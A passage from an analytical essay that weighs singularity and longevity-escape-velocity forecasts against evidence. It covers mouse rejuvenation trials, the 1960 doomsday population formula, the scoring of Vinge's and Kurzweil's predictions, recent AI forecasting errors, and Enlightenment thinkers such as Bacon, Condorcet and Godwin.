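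They also calculated how far death rates must fall to add one year to life expectancy. Raising men's life expectancy from 82 to 83 takes a fall of 9.5 percent at all ages, and raising women's from 88 to 89 takes 20.3 percent. The figure for men is close to de Grey's 10 percent, so the two sides roughly agree on the fall required, at least for men, but disagree about whether medicine can achieve it.

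These studies mostly use period life expectancy, which combines the death rates of people of all ages in one year. *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains* (Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas, 2025) instead follows people born in the same year in 23 rich countries. In the leading countries, life expectancy rose by 0.46 years per birth year between 1900 and 1938. If that pace had continued, people born in 1980 would live to 100 on average. For people born from 1939 to 2000, six forecasting methods give a gain of 0.22 to 0.29 years per birth year, and the forecast average lifespan stays below 100 for every birth year in that range.

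The researchers tested five of the methods on people born from 1919 to 1938, whose lifespans are largely known. Some methods were too pessimistic, but the errors were too small to explain all of the forecast slowdown.

The slowdown is weak evidence about escape velocity, however. In the researchers' Swiss example, 54 percent of it comes from children under five, because child deaths are now so rare that there are few left to prevent. Saving infants raises life expectancy at birth but adds nothing to the remaining years of a 50-year-old. The contribution from people over 60 barely changed, falling from 0.11 to 0.09 years per birth year. It rose only to 0.21 when Andrade and colleagues assumed that death rates would improve twice as fast as forecast. The small size of this contribution is a much bigger problem for Kurzweil's date than the slowdown.

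### Four therapies in a thousand mice

In 2004, de Grey proposed a test in which researchers would take mice from a long-lived strain, start treating them two thirds of the way through their normal lifespan, and try to triple the time they had left. He thought success within ten years was highly likely with funding of perhaps $100 million a year.

Nobody has passed this test. LEV Foundation, which de Grey heads, now aims to take mice that normally live 30 months, start treatment at 18 months of age, and add at least 12 months to both their average and maximum lifespan. This would double their remaining life instead of trebling it.

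LEV Foundation's *Robust Mouse Rejuvenation* describes the first large attempt, which began in 2023 with 500 male and 500 female mice. Treatment started at about 19 months, roughly equivalent to 60 in a human. The researchers divided each sex into ten groups and tested four therapies, separately and in combination:

- rapamycin, a drug that alters metabolism, mixed into the food;
- a drug intended to kill senescent cells, which have stopped dividing but remain in the tissue;
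- a gene therapy to lengthen telomeres, the protective ends of chromosomes;
- blood-forming stem cells from young donors.

The last mouse died in February 2025. Mice that received all four therapies lived longer on average than untreated mice and those given sham treatments, but the oldest did not live radically longer. The foundation calls this a "qualified win".

Among males, the full combination of four therapies did better than rapamycin alone for most of the study, which supports combining therapies. Among females, rapamycin alone worked nearly as well as all four. Females that received the other three without rapamycin survived as well as the best groups for about a year, then died faster until their survival matched that of untreated mice. The foundation infers that the damage came back and that a single treatment is not enough.

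The results for females are awkward for de Grey's theory because rapamycin helped them most. It is the only one of the four therapies that does not repair damage, and it partly imitates the effects of eating less. De Grey had argued in 2004 that treatments of this kind would lengthen human life by a much smaller proportion than they do in mice, so he should expect rapamycin to help people the least of the four.

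The foundation has designed a second study with 2,000 mice, eight therapies and repeated doses. It had hoped to start in the second half of 2025 but needs about $5 million. Because such sums are still hard to raise, de Grey can fairly say that his funding condition was never met.

### The first human trial of cell reprogramming

Another approach is to make old cells behave like young ones. Shinya Yamanaka found that four genes can return an adult cell to a state like that of an embryonic cell, from which it can become any kind of cell. Fully reverting cells inside the body could cause tumours, so researchers now try to revert them only partially.

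The Boston company Life Biosciences is testing partial reprogramming in people with glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve. *World-first* (Ledford, 2026) reported the first treatment in June 2026. The therapy uses three of Yamanaka's four genes and leaves out the one most closely linked to cancer. Doctors inject it into the eye, and patients then take a daily antibiotic for eight weeks to switch the genes on, according to the Chinese news report *全球首个细胞“返老还童”人体试验取得阶段性成功* (凤凰网, 2026).

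The company presented results from the first three patients in October. Park (2026) reported in *Eye Cells May Have Been Rejuvenated for the First Time in People* that the treatment appeared safe and that two patients had early signs of better vision. The next group will receive three times the dose.

Three patients are too few to establish much. Even if the treatment caused a serious side effect in 30 percent of patients, there would be about a one in three chance that none of the first three had it. The trial is also about sight, and even a complete cure for glaucoma would hardly change g, because few people die of it. The method would matter more for longevity if it later worked in the heart or brain. LEV Foundation warns that even then reprogramming would leave some damage, such as stiff links between the proteins outside cells.

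### What past trends can't measure

De Grey replies to Olshansky that nobody disputes the trend. He agrees that lifespans will rise by more than another decade only with fundamental breakthroughs against ageing, but objects that the paper's title calls such breakthroughs implausible and the paper gives no basis for this. William Mair, a biologist who studies ageing, makes a similar point in Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits* (2024). Nobody introduced a treatment meant to slow human ageing between 1990 and 2019, so data from those years can't show whether one would work.

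Olshansky and his colleagues concede much of this, writing that the limits they found are "not brick walls". Olshansky has had a bet since 2000 with the biologist Steven Austad, who says the first person to live to 150 has already been born. Both men agree that Austad can win only with a breakthrough, probably by mid-century.

The reply is correct, but it doesn't support any particular date. If past trends are no guide to future therapies, Kurzweil's 2029 needs evidence from the therapies themselves. At the end of 2026, that evidence comes mainly from mice whose maximum lifespan barely increased and from three people with glaucoma. To add a year of life per year by 2029, a therapy would have to be in wide use by then, which would leave researchers little time to find out whether it lengthens life at all.

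Kurzweil could answer that he is talking about the diligent, who may do better than the average. Some groups do live longer, such as the richest 1 percent of American men, who in 2014 lived to 87 on average, almost 15 years longer than the poorest 1 percent. But this is a one-time advantage, and 15 extra years spread over a lifetime of 87 come to about two months per year, again far below the threshold.

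### Whether this is a singularity

De Grey does not think his threshold limits prediction the way Vinge's does. In his 2006 talk, he described the singularity as change so fast that people can't foresee even what kind of technology will arrive, and called escape velocity "a rather less dramatic phenomenon". Futurismic's *Aubrey de Grey on the Singularity* quotes him as saying that only self-improving computers could create an event horizon, because human intelligence would otherwise limit the pace of change. Fight Aging!'s *Radical Life Extension and the Singularity* also endorses the view that much longer lives have little to do with the singularity proper.

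De Grey's view of what can be predicted is nearly the reverse of Vinge's. Vinge thought he could roughly date the arrival of greater-than-human minds but not describe what followed. *The Unmasking of True Human Nature* (2009) argues that fundamental breakthroughs are unpredictable but that the refinements after them are "remarkably predictable". De Grey's example is powered flight. For centuries engineers misjudged how hard it was to fly, but once they had a working aircraft, they were usually right about how to improve it.

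One example can't establish a general rule, and this one is weak because passenger aircraft have not become faster since Concorde. De Grey says people could not be bothered to make them faster, and expects more persistence against ageing. But fuel costs and noise also held supersonic flight back, and medicine could meet its own obstacles that motivation does not remove.

The threshold is also hard to recognise when it comes. For the 60-year-old whose risk of death stays at 1 percent a year, a life table compiled in any single year would show about 21 years left, because it assumes that risk will rise with age as usual. It would show the same 21 years at 70 and at 80. Statisticians would notice that death rates were falling unusually fast, but whether the person has 21 years left or 100 depends on therapies that nobody has made yet, and Popper argued that such future knowledge cannot be predicted.

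Some early effects would be fairly easy to forecast. The world now has roughly 130 million births and 60 million deaths a year. If deaths fell to 10 million and births stayed the same, the population would grow by about 3.6 billion over 30 years instead of 2.1 billion. De Grey therefore expected overpopulation to take many decades. He also expected retirement benefits to disappear, since they exist to support frail people.

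Reactions to the prospect of longer life are harder to foresee. De Grey predicted that "pandemonium" would begin as soon as a striking result in mice led the public to expect a therapy, well before any reached people. People might then refuse dangerous but necessary jobs. A one in 10,000 chance of death shortens expected life by about a day and a half for someone with 40 years left, but by more than five weeks for someone with 1,000 years left. De Grey also warned of violence if only the rich could get treatment.

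These forecasts could easily be wrong, but they are about people with ordinary minds and familiar fears, so economists and historians have relevant evidence to draw on. A world past this threshold would be unpredictable in about the same way as the world after the contraceptive pill or the internet was to people before them, so it would not be a singularity by Vinge's standard.

That could change if AI produced the therapies. Kurzweil gives the same date, 2029, for AI that can do everything a human can. If such machines went on to surpass people and cure ageing, the world afterwards might be very hard to foresee, mainly because of the machines.

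## What the record of forecasts shows

Vinge thought of the singularity as a wall across the future, while Hanson expected our view of the future to fade gradually with distance, as it always has. A good enough record of forecasts could distinguish between the two, because accuracy would depend on how far ahead people look if Hanson is right, and on which date they are looking at if Vinge is.

### Calibration, information and lead time

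A forecaster is calibrated if events happen as often as the forecasts imply. For example, it should rain on about 70 percent of the days with a 70 percent forecast. Calibrated forecasts can still be unhelpful. Where it rains on 30 percent of days, someone who forecasts 30 percent every day is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help people decide when to carry an umbrella.

The Brier score measures both calibration and usefulness. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If an event happens on 30 percent of days, forecasting 30 percent every day scores 0.21. A calibrated forecaster who gives 90 percent on a quarter of days and 10 percent on the rest scores 0.09, which is 57 percent lower. This reduction is a simple measure of how much information the forecasts contain.

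Forecasts normally become less informative as lead time, the gap between forecast and event, gets longer. In the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that highly respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going (Harford 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). He then collected forecasts from nearly 300 experts over about two decades. In their book *Superforecasting*, Tetlock and Dan Gardner report that the experts' accuracy fell towards chance for events about five years ahead.

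Some subjects can be predicted further ahead than others. In a 2023 study, Tetlock and colleagues scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons but not at predicting changes to national borders. As forecasts looked further ahead, accuracy also fell faster on subjects where specialists had no advantage to begin with. A single date after which all human affairs become unpredictable would therefore be something new.

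The table uses invented figures to show how much of the error five-year forecasts might remove if Hanson is right, if discoveries are accelerating, or if prediction hits a wall in 2030.

| Year of forecast | Year it is about | Fog | Faster discovery | Wall in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 2020 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 2020 | 2025 | 40% | 25% | 40% |
| 2024 | 2029 | 40% | 10% | 40% |
| 2026 | 2031 | 40% | 5% | 0% |

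The record of past forecasts can neither confirm nor rule out a date beyond which prediction fails. Forecasts about the years before that date would be as good as usual, and nobody can score a forecast about 2031 until 2031. The record can show whether the period over which forecasts are reliable is getting shorter, as it would if discovery were speeding up.

Large errors alone do not show this, because they can come from a bias that forecasters could correct. Suppose five forecasts of a test score turn out to be 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 points too low. The average squared error is 102, and 100 of that comes from the average miss of ten points. Adding ten points to the next forecast should remove about 98 percent of the squared error, if the bias stays the same.

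### The population formula that reached infinity in 2026

In 1960 three members of the University of Illinois's electrical engineering department published a formula that gave the world an infinite population in November 2026. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, started from a contrast between people and other animals. Fruit flies in a bottle compete for food, so their population grows more slowly as it gets more crowded. People can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might be better at overcoming natural hazards and grow faster. The three assumed that the growth rate rises with a power of the population, and fitted the resulting curve to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958:

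N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

N is the number of people and t is the year. The exponent is so close to 1 that the formula behaves almost exactly like 1/(T − t), the opening section's example of a quantity that becomes infinite at a finite time. Each doubling takes about half the time left before T. The formula fitted two thousand years of data with a typical error of 7 percent. The table compares its values for later years with United Nations estimates.

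| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) | Formula divided by actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 0.9 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 0.9 |
| 1994 | 5.6 | 5.7 | 1.0 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 1.1 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 | 1.6 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 | 3.4 |
| 2025 | 96 | 8.2 | 12 |

For about 40 years the formula predicted the total population well. The mathematician Brad Willms noted in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that in 1994, halfway to the date, the population was slightly larger than the formula predicted. But it was growing at only about 1.5 percent a year, and the formula required 3 percent. The totals still agreed only because the population had grown faster than the formula required in the 1960s and 1970s. Anyone who checked the growth rate as well as the total could have seen that the formula would fail more than thirty years before the date.

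Von Foerster and colleagues gave their date a margin of 5.5 years either way. That margin covers scatter in the data if the formula is right, but not the chance that the formula stops applying. They also calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. Each error is roughly 15 to 25 percent of the time then remaining. The forecast's apparent steady improvement as the date approaches shows only that the older data lie on the same curve as the newer data.

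The choice of day was partly a joke. Von Foerster's birthday was 13 November, and the University of Illinois Alumni Association's *Ingenious* (2020) calls the formula "tongue-in-cheek". The forecast was also conditional on growth continuing as it had for two thousand years. Von Foerster and his co-authors recommended reducing the average family to just over two children to prevent the outcome. The world average has since fallen from about five children per woman to a little over two, largely because parents wanted smaller families.

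Alexander (2019), in *1960*, attributes the failure to a broken feedback loop. More people produced more technology, and better technology supported more people, until population growth slowed in the 1960s. He suggests that AI might restore the loop, because people could spend money on AI researchers instead of waiting for human ones to be born.

On 13 November 2026, the date for which the formula gave an infinite population, the world had about 8.3 billion people, and nothing unusual happened to the total. The infinity marked a limit of one model, which had stopped working long before then. Other forecasters could make predictions beyond that limit. A United Nations projection from the late 1950s put the population in 2000 at about 6.3 billion, closer to the actual figure than the formula's 6.9 billion. Demographers had considered separately how birth rates and death rates would change,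 whereas the formula was based on the assumption that the causes of past growth would continue.

### Vinge's window, ranking and signs

In 1993 Vinge gave his window of 2005 to 2030. He named dates because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like his for thirty years, and a forecast that something is always thirty years away can never be proved wrong. I. J. Good had also given a date, writing that an ultraintelligent machine would more probably than not appear in the twentieth century, and he was wrong. *The Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2010) gives the same window as Vinge's 1993 forecast. Vinge thought people might by then have learned more about the run-up, but no more about the world afterwards.

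Vinge's window closes in 2030, four years from now. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Sam Altman had said, "We are now, like, in the singularity". But Altman runs a company that sells AI, and Vinge's definition requires minds greater than human ones. Today's systems come closer to that in mathematics than in many other kinds of work. If such minds appear by 2030, Vinge will have made an impressive forecast up to 37 years ahead, especially since AI was out of fashion at the time. One success would be little evidence of his calibration, though, because he never gave the window a probability, and if enough people name dates, some will be right by luck.

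Vinge was less accurate about how a singularity would come about. In a message of September 1998, he ranked the possibilities, though he called it "really foolish" to bet on them. He put a very hard takeoff from computing spread across many small devices first and "no Singularity" second. Intelligence amplification tied for third with "Metaman", the idea that people and their machines are gradually becoming one global organism. The leading AI systems of 2026 run in large data centres, and none of the four possibilities he named resembles them.

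Vinge's signs to watch for were more useful, since they let people revise a forecast before the event. The table combines signs from his 1993 essay with those in his 1998 replies to critics.

| Sign | What it would suggest | Situation in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware progress levels off in the early 2000s because chip design becomes too complex to automate | No singularity | Processor speeds levelled off, but computing power per dollar kept rising |
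| Programmers build the largest systems by less predictable, biological methods | Singularity | Developers train neural networks whose behaviour they can't fully predict |
| The most effective research groups have no crippling shortage of skilled people | Singularity | AI does a growing share of research, but people still direct much of it |
| Technological unemployment persists | Singularity | No large effect on employment so far |

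Vinge's prediction about biological methods was specific and has held up well. He wrote that in "ten or fifteen years" the most powerful systems might best be described in biological terms, and in 2012 a neural network won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin.

Unemployment is a weaker test because Vinge gave no threshold or date for it. If unemployment doesn't rise, he could be wrong, or the change could be at an early stage. The test would be more useful if people agreed in advance how long to wait.

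### Do people predict what they hope to live to see?

Critics often suspect that singularity dates reflect the forecaster's age. In 1993 Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at MIT, listed colleagues who had publicly predicted uploading and found that their predicted dates matched the years they would turn 70. The writer Kevin Kelly later turned this into the Maes–Garreau law, named after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau. It holds that people place favourable predictions about technology at the latest date that still falls within their own lives.

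Maes had a short list of people she knew, but Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala later analysed 95 dated predictions of human-level AI, which made a larger test possible. If everyone predicted AI for their own seventieth birthday, age and predicted waiting time would have a correlation of −1. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* reports a correlation of −0.017 in these data, so age and predicted waiting time were almost unrelated. The law therefore probably fails for human-level AI. It might still hold for uploading, which offers the forecaster an escape from death, but nobody has tested that on a comparable set of predictions.

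Armstrong and Sotala found a different pattern. Predictors of all ages most often put AI 15 to 25 years away, which is near enough to matter to an audience but far enough off that the forecaster rarely has to answer for it soon. Platt had complained of the same pattern.

Armstrong and Sotala's best-known result, that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts, was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced it to a spreadsheet error, and both researchers agreed. The corrected data do not support the view that expertise is useless for such predictions.

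### The dispute over Kurzweil's score

Kurzweil has published far more dated forecasts than Vinge, so his record should be easier to judge. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), Kurzweil scored 147 forecasts for 2009 from his book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He counted 115 as entirely correct, 12 as "essentially correct", 17 as partly correct and 3 as wrong. The first two groups make up 86 percent of the total, a figure he still quotes.

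Stuart Armstrong, Sotala's co-author, asked volunteers to judge the same book's forecasts on a five-point scale from true to false and reported the results in *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013). The software engineer Dan Luu scored a different set, a Wikipedia list that an admirer had cited in support of the 86 percent.

| Who scored | Forecasts | Right or mostly right |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 147 for 2009 | 86% |
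| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 for 2009 | 42% |
| A second group of volunteers | 172 for 2009 | 30% |
| 34 later volunteers | 105 for 2019 | about 24% |
| Luu | Wikipedia's list | 7% |

Much of the gap comes from loose wording. Kurzweil predicted that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry" by 2009. He counts this as true because people carried phones in shirt pockets and wore small music players on their sleeves. A reader who imagined computers sewn into the fabric would count it as false. He also treats forecasts as essentially correct if they were only "a few years away" in 2009, because the book gave decades, not exact years. In a later interview with TWiT, he said the 86 percent were correct "within one year", a stricter rule than the one he had used.

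A forecaster's score also depends on how predictions are divided into claims. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long journeys and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first claim false and the second true. Counting them separately gives the forecast a score of 50 percent, even though it was wrong about the more interesting claim.

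Kurzweil is not unusual in grading himself generously. Andy Hines, a professional futurist, reported on his blog Hinesight that 66 percent of his own forecasts from the 1990s were correct and another 22 percent essentially correct. Independent scorers can be too harsh, for instance when they don't know that a product exists. Interpreting any of these percentages also requires knowing how surprising the forecasts were. Armstrong thought even 30 percent was much better than chance for such specific claims, though he had no exact figure for chance.

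The volunteers' scores allow a rough check on how accuracy changes with lead time, because the forecasts for 2009 and 2019 come from the same book. The share judged true or mostly true fell from 42 percent at ten years to about 24 percent at twenty. The comparison is not exact, because different people judged the two sets and the later forecasts were often bolder. The drop fits the ordinary pattern of accuracy fading as forecasts reach further ahead.

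Kurzweil's errors also have a pattern. His forecasts about software have done better than those about hardware materials and biology. All five of the 2019 forecasts that every volunteer judged false concerned lifelike virtual contact, such as three-dimensional phone calls and convincing artificial touch. He claims that the price and capacity of information technology follow smooth curves, but that the success of particular companies, or peace in the Middle East, remains unpredictable. A curve for computing power can show when a device for virtual contact becomes affordable, but not whether anyone can build it well or whether people will want it. A forecast can also come true for reasons that have little to do with the curve, as when the pandemic moved many classes and meetings online in 2020.

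Luu attributes Kurzweil's errors to a habit of "rounding up". In 2001, for example, Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, when the increase was about 0.3 years worldwide and 0.2 in the United States. Luu found that the more accurate forecasters knew one subject deeply and learned from their mistakes, while those who applied one big idea to everything did badly even if the idea was right. He notes that Tetlock reached a similar conclusion from very different data.

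If Kurzweil is simply too early, his forecasts could still be useful, because the bias could be corrected. One suggestion is that everything takes about ten years longer than he expects, in which case most of the 2019 forecasts should be true by 2029. Another is that everything takes twice as long, which would move the date to 2039. If many are still false in 2039, no adjustment of the dates would make them useful.

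Kurzweil's most important forecast is still open and looks much better than his average. In 1999 he predicted that AI would match people at everything by 2029. According to TWiT, a conference of experts at Stanford the next year put that about a century away. At the end of 2026, Kurzweil's date is plainly the better of the two. He also correctly predicted that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 1998, another forecast about software. People who judged him by his overall success rate would have given both forecasts too little weight.

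### Eighteen months of AI forecasts

Recent forecasts about AI, by contrast, have mostly underestimated progress. Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) compares forecasts by several groups with 18 months of results. The general public and superforecasters, people with the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most. AI experts were closer but still expected slower progress than occurred. Leaders of AI companies were the only group to be mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. Todd estimates that a reader would have done well to assume that whatever these leaders promised in six months would take six to 18 months.

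| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, in human working hours | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
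| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd traces many of his errors to two causes. Progress had sped up in 2024, and early in 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also failed to see that a rise from 2 to 4 percent on a test is as large a step as one from 10 to 20 percent. After seeing the smaller rise, adding two points to a score of 10 gives a forecast of 12, while doubling it gives 20. By the end of 2025 he had corrected both mistakes, and his forecasts improved.

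The improvement is good evidence of bias rather than a limit on foresight, because forecasters could not overcome a real limit by correcting their errors. The scenario *AI 2027*, which many readers thought extreme when it came out in 2025, is further evidence of this. Events have moved 70 to 90 percent as fast as it described. It underestimated revenue, projecting $38 billion a year for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. But a detailed account written well over a year ahead would not have come so close if events had already become unpredictable.

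The misses are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because test scores, task lengths and revenue all depend on how fast AI is improving, and one wrong belief about that pace makes all the forecasts wrong together. Todd's own formal forecasts are too few to test his calibration. He counts three of five within his stated ranges. If he meant each range to have an 80 percent chance of containing the answer, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would do that badly or worse about one time in four, assuming the questions were independent.

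### Bias or horizon?

A bias in forecasts is easy to correct only if its direction and size stay the same. For most of the history of AI, forecasts of human-level machines were too early. Someone who corrected for this in 2025 by moving every date later would have made the recent errors worse. Moving every date earlier now could lead to the opposite mistake. Todd's median forecast of $225 billion for AI revenue at the end of 2026 already looks like it may be too high.

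The recent errors also varied greatly in size, so a single correction, such as halving every waiting time, would have left much of the error in place. With waiting times halved, the forecast for task length would have been about right, but Todd's expectation that FrontierMath scores would reach 97 percent in 2030 would still have been more than a year too late. The researchers' date for a famous mathematical problem would have moved from 2054 to about 2039, almost 13 years too late.

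The remaining forecast errors are largest where forecasters had to judge whether AI could do something of a new kind. Todd gave only a 7 percent chance that AI would solve such a problem by the end of 2027, partly because he expected a wide gap between solving questions with known answers and producing new ideas. Trend lines did not settle the question, and Popper would have expected forecasting to be difficult here because the answer depended on discoveries that nobody had made.

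Forecasts about the rest of society have held up much better. Most forecasters, including Todd, expected AI to have no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and so far it hasn't had one. If the prediction horizon were shrinking for human affairs in general, these forecasts should be failing too. So far, forecasters have been able to predict how people live much further ahead than what AI can do. That difference could shrink if AI begins to change the economy as fast as it has changed mathematics.

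AI forecasters are improving. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs. The professionals won by 0.26 points per question, which is statistically indistinguishable from a tie, compared with about 20 in the second quarter of 2025. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that researchers now need to find out how AI's success declines on less ordinary questions, such as conditional forecasts of how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash.

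AI forecasters could also make the test for a horizon practical. Alexander notes that a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks to answer a question. Programs could cheaply answer the same large set of questions every year, at lead times from a month to a decade. Researchers could see whether accuracy at each lead time was falling. The programs would have to stay the same from year to year, because improvements in them could hide a horizon that was getting closer. Nobody could score a five-year forecast made today until December 2031, a year after Vinge's window closes.

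## Where the wish to control the future came from

People have spent more than thirty years making forecasts and plans for a future that Vinge called unknowable. According to the control critique, this is because all four variants express a wish to master the future. The critique traces that wish to the Enlightenment, the European movement that trusted reason and science and reached its height in the eighteenth century. The obvious places to look for it are the writings of Francis Bacon, the marquis de Condorcet, William Godwin and Pierre-Simon Laplace. A rival account traces the singularity to religious beliefs about the end of the world.

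### Prediction and power

The English philosopher Francis Bacon wanted knowledge that people could use. In *The Great Instauration*, he called for a new method that would let the mind exercise its proper authority over nature. In his *First Book of Aphorisms*, he wrote that "human knowledge and human power meet in one", because nobody can produce an effect without knowing its cause. He added that people have to obey nature in order to command it, so he didn't expect knowledge to free anyone from natural law.

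Bacon's *New Atlantis*, an unfinished story published after his death in 1626, describes an island with a research institute whose purpose includes "the effecting of all things possible". Its 36 fellows breed new kinds of animals, knowing in advance which kind each mixture will produce. They also tour the cities to forecast plagues, food shortages, storms and floods, and advise people on how to prevent or remedy them. Bacon valued foresight because it lets people act. A forecast of a food shortage would be useful if it led a city to prevent the shortage, even though the forecast would then look wrong.

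Condorcet, a French mathematician and revolutionary politician, saw that people can also control chance without predicting individual events. In *10th Epoch. Future Progress of Man*, the last chapter of his 1795 *Sketch* of human progress, he proposed that workers pay into common funds. If 100 workers each save 10 livres and 40 reach old age, each survivor receives 25 livres, ignoring interest, even though nobody knew beforehand who would survive. Condorcet called this "setting chance against chance", and he ended the book with a vision of humanity released from chance's "dominion".

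He argued that people could forecast history much as they forecast nature, almost with certainty when they knew the laws and with considerable probability when they had only past experience. He asked forecasters to claim no more certainty than their observations justified. He expected all of the Americas to become independent soon, and most of the mainland had by 1825, but he was wrong to expect the religions of Asia to collapse quickly.

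In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814), Laplace, another French mathematician, imagined an intelligence that knows every force in nature and the position of everything in it at one moment. If it could also analyse all this information, nothing would be uncertain to it, including the future. He thought astronomy gave people a feeble idea of such a mind. In his view, science kept bringing them closer to it, but they would always remain "infinitely removed" from it and would therefore need probabilities.

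Laplace's famous passage expresses confidence in science, but no wish to control anything. An astronomer who predicts an eclipse can't prevent it. The intelligence Laplace imagined would see a future that the present had already fixed, whereas Bacon wanted the future to depend on what people chose to do. The passage is therefore good evidence that thinkers of Laplace's time hoped to predict the future better, but not that they hoped to control it.

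### Longer lives and better minds

Bacon's researchers also work on ageing. Hermits live to a great age in their deep caves, and a drink called Water of Paradise prolongs life. The researchers experiment on animals to learn what they might do for the human body, and have kept some animals alive after removing organs that Europeans consider vital. A list of research goals that appeared with the story also includes restoring youth and strengthening the intellect, without explaining how.

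Condorcet expected better medicine, food and housing to lengthen life until people died only from accidents or from a slow decay that came later and later. But he was more careful than his reputation suggests. "Certainly man will not become immortal", he wrote, but the average lifespan might increase indefinitely. He pointed out that "indefinitely" has two meanings, and said he didn't know which applied.

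Suppose the average lifespan is 40 years. If it rises by 20 years in the next century, 10 in the one after, then 5, and so on, it increases forever but never reaches 80. If it instead rises by 5 years every century, it eventually passes any figure, and reaches 1,000 after 19,200 years. That gain is still only a twentieth of a year per year, far below de Grey's threshold of one. The average lifespan can therefore grow without limit while people still age and die roughly when they expect to. Condorcet anticipated the hope behind the escape-velocity variant, but not the idea of a critical speed.

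Condorcet also described a feedback loop in which better science improves teaching and better teaching speeds up science, so that a student leaving school in the 1790s might know more mathematics than Newton had discovered. He estimated that hardly one talented person in fifty received the necessary education. Teaching all of them would multiply the number of trained minds by about fifty, though only once. He insisted that none of this required people to become more intelligent, because better instruments, methods and notation would be enough. His loop therefore resembles Kurzweil's accelerating progress more than Good's intelligence explosion.

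Condorcet asked only at the end of the chapter whether people's natural abilities might improve as well. He reasoned that because breeders had changed domestic animals, parents might pass on gains in strength, intellect and even moral feeling. He thought education might alter the body's organisation and that children might inherit the change, an idea biologists now reject in that form. His conjecture is a clear forerunner of the transhuman variant.

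Condorcet recognised a prediction horizon. He asked whether progress might one day produce more people than the Earth could feed, and answered that nobody could say. If it did, people would by then have knowledge of which "our short-sighted understandings can scarcely form an idea". His view is close to weak unpredictability and, like Popper's later argument, rests on the growth of knowledge. Condorcet still predicted that people in that distant period would have learned to limit births, so the practice of calling the far future obscure and then describing it dates back to at least the 1790s.

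Condorcet had personal reasons to look far ahead. According to the preface to *Outlines of the Historical View of the Progress of the Human Mind*, an English translation of 1802, he wrote the work as an outlaw, and he died in a prison cell in 1794. In a note to a 2004 translation, *Sketch for a Historical Picture of the Progress of the Human Mind*, Keith Michael Baker writes that there is still no definitive edition and that the 1795 text has passages that are not in the surviving manuscript. Condorcet presumably added them himself, but arguments that depend on his exact words need some care.

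Godwin, an English writer, was bolder. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William Godwin* (2000) describes him as the founder of philosophical anarchism. In *An Enquiry Concerning Political Justice* (1793), he started from a saying he attributed to Benjamin Franklin, that "mind will one day become omnipotent over matter". If mind could rule all other matter, he asked, why not the matter of our bodies, and "why may not man one day be immortal?"

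The evidence that Franklin said this is thin. Godwin heard it from the philosopher Richard Price, whose nephew confirmed only that Price often repeated it. In a later edition Godwin acknowledged that Franklin seemed to have been thinking of machines and saving labour. Godwin himself put his hopes in cheerfulness, clear thinking, benevolence and attention. He observed that a man can walk twenty miles half-heartedly and arrive exhausted, or do so with a strong motive and arrive fresh. He reasoned from this that better attention might one day keep the whole body in order, but he thought people would first have to give up sleep, because attention lapses during it.

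Godwin argued that people already have a little power over their bodies, that mind is progressive, and that this power will therefore grow "beyond any bounds we are able to prescribe to it". The conclusion does not follow, because something can keep growing without passing a fixed limit, as in Condorcet's example of a lifespan that rises for ever towards 80. Malthus attacked both men on this point in 1798. He argued that breeders could go on producing sheep with smaller heads and legs, but never with a head and legs as small as a rat's. He also objected that longer lives would leave the Earth more crowded unless sexual desire declined faster than lifespans rose. Godwin had already predicted that his immortals would stop having children.

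The table compares the four writers with the four variants.

| Writer | AI | Transhuman | Virtual | Escape velocity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bacon | No. Machines imitate how animals and people move, not how they think | Partly. Stronger bodies, and stronger intellect as a goal | No. Researchers create illusions but no software minds | Partly. Longer life, but no critical rate of progress |
| Condorcet | No | Yes, through inherited improvements | No | Partly. No known limit to lifespan, but no critical rate |
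| Godwin | No | Partly. People learn to attend to many things at once | No | Partly. Immortality through willpower, not medicine |
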